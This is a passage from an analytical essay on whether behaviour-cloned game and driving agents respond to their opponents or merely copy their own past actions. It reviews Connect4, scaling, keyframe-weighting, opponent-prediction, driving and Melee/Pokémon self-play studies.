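Their main guarantee concerns a method with two phases. One player explores, choosing actions whose features the data cover poorly, while the expert plays the other side. Ordinary cloning then copies the expert's replies. If $g$ is the permitted Nash gap and $B$ limits the size of the game's unknown coefficients, the number of questions to the expert is, up to logarithmic factors, at most of the order of

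$$\frac{H^7 d^4 B^4}{g^2}.$$

This bound does not depend on the number of states or the coverage of any earlier recordings, but it does depend steeply on the length of the match and the number of features.

Viano and colleagues first tried cloning on a two-player race on a 3 × 3 grid, which has 72 states. A clone with 288 features, one for each state and action, fitted its training data perfectly but remained exploitable. So did a clone with 80 features describing the directions and distances to the opponent and the goal. But a small network with 262 parameters, made mostly of linear layers, reached a Nash gap of zero. A clone's response to a situation missing from the demonstrations can therefore depend heavily on how its input is represented, even when the demonstrations are adequate.

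### An opponent built to leave the recordings

Connect4 shows how the problem hurts play. Two players take turns dropping pieces into a grid of seven columns and six rows, and the first to line up four wins. The player who moves first can always force a win with perfect play. Viano and colleagues trained two networks to play as the first player by copying a perfect solver. One was an ordinary clone. The other copied the solver's replies to an opponent that a separate network steered towards poorly covered positions.

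They then built an opponent to exploit the clones' mistakes. This opponent plays random inferior moves while the solver rates its position as lost, avoiding only those that would let the clone win on its next turn. This takes the game into positions that perfect players seldom reach. Once a mistake by the clone gives the opponent a winning position, the opponent switches to perfect play. The other five opponents choose moves at random but favor those the solver rates highly. The table reports their randomness as entropy in nats, which would be about 1.95 for a player choosing equally among all seven columns.

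| Opponent | Randomness | Ordinary clone's win rate | Win rate with exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built to exploit mistakes | | 0% | 21% |
| Noisy solver, level 1 | 0.96 | 0% | 32% |
| Noisy solver, level 2 | 1.25 | 5% | 60% |
| Noisy solver, level 3 | 1.45 | 21% | 81% |
| Noisy solver, level 4 | 1.59 | 40% | 92% |
| Noisy solver, level 5 | 1.69 | 54% | 97% |

Data from the exploring opponent helped at every level, but the resulting player still failed to win in 79% of its games against the opponent built to exploit it. A perfect first player would have won every game, so exploration had not covered everything that mattered. The figures are averages over three random seeds.

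The ordinary clone also never beat the least noisy solver, which wasn't designed to exploit anyone. The clone's results improved as opponents became more random, though random play should take the game even further from the recordings. Most likely the weaker opponents failed to exploit its mistakes. A win rate depends on both how often the clone replies badly and how well the opponent exploits those replies, so it is a poor measure of either.

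These results also do not show whether the ordinary clone ignored its opponent's pieces. It may have used them but lacked the right replies. Or, if the solver's games against itself were similar enough, the clone could have predicted the solver's moves largely from its own pieces and learned little about the opponent's. Swapping the opponent's pieces in recorded positions would help distinguish these possibilities.

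### Before blaming a bad reply on ignoring the opponent

A closed-loop test of the blocker should include high punches, low punches and grabs. If the experimenter tried only low punches and grabs, the blocker would block low every time and seem to ignore its opponent. Adding high punches would show that it does respond to its opponent but has no separate reply to a grab. Any such test needs at least two opponent moves that appear in the recordings and call for different replies. A policy that replies to those moves in the same way, in otherwise familiar situations, is much more likely to be ignoring its opponent.

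The recordings must contain the new opponent's moves in comparable positions. A clone trained on a thousand grabs in the middle of the stage may learn little about a grab at the edge. The experimenter should also check how the demonstrators replied, because a clone that blocks half of all grabs may be copying people who did the same.

A new opponent can also put the agent itself into unfamiliar states, which may have happened to the Fox player that Hamelink trained only against other characters. To rule this out as the cause of a bad reply, the experimenter can start each trial from a recorded state of the agent, change the opponent's move, and score only the first reply, before it affects anything else.

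## Whether data, scale or reward training restores the response

A developer whose cloned player ignores its opponent can collect more recordings, train a larger network, give critical frames more weight, or let the player learn from rewards in live play. The information and shortcut explanations predict different results for these remedies, so trying each one also tests the explanations.

| Remedy | If opponents add little to the training score | If the agent's own past is a shortcut |
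|---|---|---|
| More recordings of the same kind | Should help slowly, as rare responses become easier to estimate | Should help less, because copying works in the new recordings too |
| More critical frames, or more weight on them | Should help | Should help only if copying fails on those frames |
| Rewards from live play | Should help if responding wins points | Should help, because copying stops paying |

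Neither explanation firmly predicts the effect of network size. A larger network might learn subtler responses or just fit the shortcut more exactly.

### More recordings and larger networks

In *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026) trained networks to imitate human players of more than 40 video games, including Doom, Quake and Fortnite. The networks choose actions 20 times a second, based on the screen and their own earlier actions. They could therefore do well on recordings by copying the earlier actions.

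To measure how much a network relies on the screen, the experimenters replace each frame of a recorded sequence with probability one half, using a frame from another scene in the same game. They leave the recorded actions alone and compare the network's predictions:

$$\text{score}(f)=\sum_{b=1}^{B}\sum_{c=1}^{C} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(o_{b,c},a_{b,c})\,\|\,f(\tilde o_{b,c},a_{b,c})\big).$$

Here $f$ is the network, $o$ the original frames, $\tilde o$ the altered ones and $a$ the recorded actions. The sum covers $B=32$ sequences, each split into $C=10$ equal stretches with a comparison at the end of each stretch. A network that only copied its earlier actions would score zero.

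The score generally rose with network size and the amount of data when networks of 150 million, 300 million, 600 million and 1.2 billion parameters were trained on 30 to 500 million frames. The trend did not hold on the smallest dataset, but even that dataset contains over 400 hours of play, far more than many cloning projects have.

More data therefore made these networks rely more on their surroundings, which counts against the view that extra recordings merely reinforce copying. The result fits the gradient starvation account better, in which a network learns the shortcut first and then learns slowly from its surroundings. The same paper shows this pattern in a toy problem, where a small network must brake when there is an obstacle, but its input also includes a brake light showing whether it braked on the previous step. Networks with at least one non-linear layer eventually learned to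 respond to the obstacle, and deeper ones learned faster. A purely linear network made no progress, which is odd because a linear rule using the obstacle alone would give the right action every time.

Codevilla and colleagues found the opposite trend in driving, where cars trained on more recordings got stuck more often. Both results can be true, because Codevilla and colleagues counted failures on the road, whereas Yue and colleagues measured sensitivity on recordings. The added driving data was also mostly routine, while the added gameplay was probably more varied.

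The score measures the size of a change, not whether the change is appropriate, and it kept rising even after networks had begun to overfit. A network that has memorised particular frames might react strongly when they disappear, so a higher score needn't mean a more appropriate response. The scores are also small. The paper plots them on a scale from about 0.006 to 0.014, below the 0.02 nats that separate a 60:40 choice from an even one.

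It is also unclear which property of the larger networks helped. The toy problem suggests it was depth, but the 600-million-parameter network has 9 layers and the 300-million-parameter one has 20. If the score rose between those two sizes, as the general trend implies, depth can't have been the reason.

### Whether larger networks responded better to enemies

None of these tests changes another player while keeping everything else the same. Swapping a frame changes the walls, doors and weapons along with any enemies, so a network could score highly by attending to the scenery.

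The closest test is a simple shooting game that the researchers built, in which a network's score is the hits it lands minus the hits it takes. Four networks of different sizes averaged between 25.3 and 26.6 over 16 runs each, with no real difference between them. Another version of the paper, with only three runs each, reported scores from 21 to 37 and put the largest network well ahead, which shows how misleading a few matches can be. The networks must use the enemy's position to some extent to hit it, but a network eight times larger apparently used it no better.

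Human judges preferred the larger networks' play overall. They counted several kinds of fault, including collisions with walls, idling and missed targets (enemies or items). The published counts for Doom and Quake add up to 10 missed targets for the smallest network, then 7, 4 and 7 in order of size, over 15 to 20 minutes of play each. These numbers are too small to establish a trend, and they are not good evidence that the judges preferred the larger networks because they aimed better.

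Yue and colleagues got about ten times as much data by using a second network to guess the actions in unlabelled videos. Pretraining the 600-million-parameter network on this data substantially lowered its test loss, but judges didn't significantly prefer its play. The guessed actions may have contained errors, so this isn't a clean test of whether more recordings would improve play.

Their fitted curve for the largest network suggests why further gains might be hard to see in the loss. With $D$ for the number of training frames, it is

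$$L(D) = 1.111 + \left(\frac{17}{D}\right)^{0.2336}.$$

The loss is perplexity on keyboard actions, and it approaches a limit of 1.111 as data increases. Halving the distance to that limit takes about 19 times as much data. At 500 million frames the distance is only 0.018, so if the fit is right, any responses the network has yet to learn can lower its average loss only slightly, though they could still decide matches.

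The shooting game would allow a much better test because its makers control everything in it. They could render the same moment with the enemy on the left, on the right or absent, keep each network's past actions fixed, and see whether larger networks change their aim more.

### Giving critical moments more weight

MIMIC's Melee players are weak at edge guarding, although their training data includes it. *Behavior-cloned Super Smash Bros. Melee bots trained on human Slippi*, a copy of their model card, attributes this to cloned players making rare strategic decisions too seldom. An obvious remedy is to give more weight in the loss to the frames where those decisions occur.

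In the earlier invented example, critical frames make up 5% of play, and using the opponent improves the prediction by 0.38 nats on each of them. The average gain is 0.019 nats. If the developer gives critical frames ten times the weight, they make up

$$\frac{10\times 0.05}{10\times 0.05+0.95}\approx 34\%$$

of the total weight, and the average gain rises to about 0.13 nats. That is nearly seven times as much incentive to learn the response.

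With unlimited data and a flexible network, a weight that depends only on the observation wouldn't change the best policy, which would still match the demonstrators' action probabilities, because the weight multiplies the loss of every possible action in that situation equally. But if the weight depends on the action, the best probabilities become proportional to $w(a)\,p(a\mid s,o)$. Suppose a demonstrator changes action on 2% of otherwise identical frames, and the developer gives those changes ten times the weight. The policy then learns to change action on about 17% of such frames. Keyframe weighting carries this risk because it selects frames by whether the demonstrator did something unexpected. The distortion disappears where the observation fully determines the action.

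Weighting and collecting new recordings also test different explanations. Weighting makes the same recorded attacks count for more in training, which should help if the network had enough examples but they had too little influence on what it learned. If it had too few examples, it may memorise the ones it has, and only new recordings would help. If neither works, the developer has good reason to check whether the network is relying on a shortcut.

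A higher blocking rate wouldn't show that weighting had worked. In the same example, the best opponent-blind policy shields on 30.5% of critical frames. Suppose the developer gives ten times the weight only to the critical frames on which an attack is coming. Attacks then make up 81% of the weight on critical frames, and the best blind policy shields on

$$0.81\times 0.90 + 0.19\times 0.05 \approx 74\%$$

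of them. It blocks more than twice as many attacks but shields just as often when no attack is coming. Only a comparison between the two cases would reveal that it still ignores the opponent. Weighting all critical frames equally, whether or not the opponent attacks, avoids this shift.

Attempts to improve Melee agents with targeted training data have had mixed results. In *Training Super Smash Bros. Melee Agents*, Lee, Hu and Do picked out examples of players returning to the stage and trained on them, but this did not significantly change the results. They found it hard to define which positions and action sequences counted as a return, so the examples may not have been good. Returning to the stage also depends more on the player's own position than on the opponent, so success would have been weak evidence that the agent was responding to its opponent.

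Hamelink's extra training on Fox-against-Fox matches helped one agent far more than the others. The matches contained the usual mix of routine and critical frames, so this training doesn't test the effect of weighting. The agent that gained most had never imitated Fox before, so it could have improved by learning to play the character, without any change in how it used information about its opponent.

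### Predicting the opponent as a second task

A developer can also train the network to predict what the opponent will do. With $b$ for the opponent's next action and $\rho$ for a new head that predicts it, the loss on each frame becomes

$$-\ln \pi_\theta(a\mid x,z) - \lambda \ln \rho_\theta(b\mid x,z),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the importance of the second task. Replay files make this cheap, because they record both players' controllers.

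Under the information explanation, cloning does little to train the network to retain information about the opponent. The second task trains it to do so on every frame, but only in the layers that the two tasks share. The new term doesn't train the action heads to use that information, so a probe could read the opponent's next move from the network even if the agent's action probabilities didn't depend on it. Of the four claims about responding to an opponent, the second task directly supports the one about representation and may support the one about the effect on actions.

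If the shortcut explanation is right, a network trained to predict the opponent's controller input in the next frame could mostly copy the last frame's input, because opponents repeat themselves too, and learn little about when an attack will start. Training it to predict the input half a second ahead would make copying less useful and better match the time a player needs to react.

Codevilla and colleagues improved overall driving by also training their network to predict the car's own speed, a task that did not concern other agents. An experimenter testing opponent prediction should therefore train a second network to predict something unrelated to the opponent, such as the agent's own future position. If both networks improve equally, the extra task helped in some general way. Swapping the opponent would then show whether only the network trained to predict the opponent had become more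 sensitive to it.

### Rewards for driving to a new destination

Reward training adds an incentive to respond that cloning lacks. Cloning gives every frame the same weight, even one where the player could lose a life, while a reward depends on the outcome. In Lee, Hu and Do's Melee project, losing a life counts as much as 400 percentage points of damage, and losing a match counts as much as 10,000. Reward training also puts the policy in situations that its own actions have produced, where repeating its past actions no longer continues a demonstrator's good decisions.

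Zhou, Shi and Li (2025), in *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, tested a combination of imitation and reward training on driving. Their benchmark keeps a car's first second of recorded motion and changes its destination. A planner with the copycat problem, meaning one that merely continues its past path, should miss many of the new destinations. A search over lane changes, turns and straight sections finds places the car could plausibly go that are as far away as the original destination. This turned 3,888 recorded Waymo scenes into 9,096 tests.

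The imitation planner is MTR, the predictor Jost and colleagues also studied, connected to a controller that drives the car. MTR proposes six paths, and with the new destinations, the planner takes the path that ends nearest the goal. The combined planner feeds MTR's internal features, the car's state and the destination into a second network, which is trained with rewards to steer and accelerate. Other cars follow a standard rule-based model that adjusts their speed to the traffic ahead.

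| Result of each drive (%) | Reached goal | Collided | Left the road | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original goals: replay of the human's path | 82.3 | 17.6 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Original goals: imitation | 51.0 | 12.2 | 4.1 | 32.7 |
| Original goals: reward only | 4.4 | 33.9 | 56.0 | 5.7 |
| Original goals: imitation and reward | 58.0 | 27.3 | 14.2 | 0.5 |
| New goals: imitation | 30.8 | 15.6 | 8.9 | 44.7 |
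| New goals: reward only | 4.1 | 32.8 | 56.3 | 6.8 |
| New goals: imitation and reward | 49.6 | 22.3 | 26.8 | 1.3 |

Adding reward training raised the share of new destinations reached from 30.8% to 49.6%, which Zhou and colleagues take as evidence that reward training reduces the copycat problem. But the combined planner receives the destination as an input, whereas the imitation planner only chooses among six paths that MTR generated without it. This difference may account for part of the gain. A fairer comparison would use an imitation planner trained with the destination as an input.

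The gain is not evidence of a better response to other cars, since collisions also rose. One defense of the combined planner is that a car that gets stuck has less opportunity to hit anything. If the drives in the last column are left out, collisions fell from 28% to 23% of the remaining drives with new destinations, but rose from 18% to 27% with the original destinations. Leaving those drives out isn't entirely fair, because the last column also includes cars that kept moving but missed their goal.

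The car in the first row replays its recorded path and can't react to anyone, yet it reached its goal in 82.3% of drives. It also collided with other cars less often than the combined planner did, 17.6% against 27.3%, even though the combined planner had reward training. The replay has an advantage, because the human chose that path with the original traffic in view. Even so, the comparison shows that a planner can complete most of these drives without responding to other cars.

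Zhou and colleagues multiplied the penalties for collisions and for leaving the road by five. In tests with new destinations, collisions then rose from 23.0% to 27.3%, while departures from the road fell from 26.8% to 23.9%. The collision penalty applies only when another vehicle is within a metre, so it gives the planner little direct warning. Zhou and colleagues also note that the planner does not handle interactions between cars perfectly. Keeping the destination fixed and changing another car's speed or position would test the response itself.

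### Self-play after cloning

In Melee, reward training encourages responses to the opponent more directly, because the agent earns points mainly by hitting the opponent. Lee, Hu and Do refined their cloned player with implicit Q-learning (IQL) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO). IQL learns which recorded actions led to good results, without new matches. PPO plays new matches and adjusts the policy based on the rewards. If exposing a shortcut requires acting in the environment, PPO should help more than IQL.

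| Average per match | Cloning | Cloning, then IQL | Cloning, then PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives taken | 0.375 | 0.501 | 0.528 |
| Damage dealt | 82.0 | 89.6 | 92.2 |
| Hits followed by another hit | 24.5% | 32.5% | 33.6% |

The two methods performed almost equally, so the table contains no evidence that live play had a special benefit. A small benefit would have been undetectable with ten matches per method and large variation between matches. The last row comes closest to measuring a response, because a second hit usually requires knowing where the first one sent the opponent. But a rehearsed combo can also land twice, and the damage dealt per opening hardly changed. All three versions still ran off the stage, and none won a match.

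The 2022 Melee player that was trained with self-play after cloning improved much more. Its developer counted each life taken as a win and reports that the cloned Falco won less than 30% of the time against the strongest built-in opponent before self-play, and more than 80% after. Its play also changed in ways that suggest some response to its opponents. It began to pressure opponents who were shielding and to use its strongest attacks on opponents who had taken a lot of damage. Those attacks are more likely to take a life because a damaged opponent flies further when hit, and a player that ignored its opponent could time them only roughly.

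People who played against it still complained that it rarely attacked opponents off the stage and that it overused strong attacks that leave the attacker exposed. Self-play may explain the second complaint. The player trained only against its latest version, which was poor at punishing missed attacks, so it lost little by missing. A player trained with rewards learns to respond to the opponents it meets in training. If its opponent always does the same thing, a fixed routine can earn as much reward as watching that opponent.

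The original Phillip, a Melee player, learned through self-play without any cloning. According to Digital Trends, it won more games than it lost against players ranked in the world's top 100. Yet it jumped to its death when an opponent crouched in a corner. Crouching there is something few copies of itself would have done in training. *Slippi-AI (Phillip II)* describes its successor, which starts from cloned human play and then adds self-play. The developer, vladfi1, says that starting this way makes it play much more like a human, but the project's page gives no win rates or tests of its reactions.

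*Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers* (2025) describes a larger project in another game, with the explicit aim of training agents to adapt to opponents. The agents learned from more than a decade of recorded human battles, first by imitation, then by reward training on fixed data that later included self-play. They choose moves based on the battle so far, without searching ahead. The best reached the top 10% of active players in anonymous online matches. A good move in Pokémon depends heavily on which creature the opponent has in play, so an agent with this rank is very unlikely to ignore its opponent completely. The rank doesn't show that the agents adapted to each person's habits. An experimenter could test this by giving an agent the same current position after two different histories, one with a cautious opponent and one with a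 reckless opponent, and comparing its choices.

The same kind of test, run on a cloned fighter before and after self-play, would show what self-play changes. Both runs would swap opponents in the same recorded frames. The 2022 player suits this well, because a penalty kept it close to its cloned policy during self-play, which should have limited changes that brought no reward. If self-play taught it to respond, its shielding should differ more between attacking and idle opponents than before. If it only shields more often against both, it may win more matches without responding to its opponent any more than it did before.
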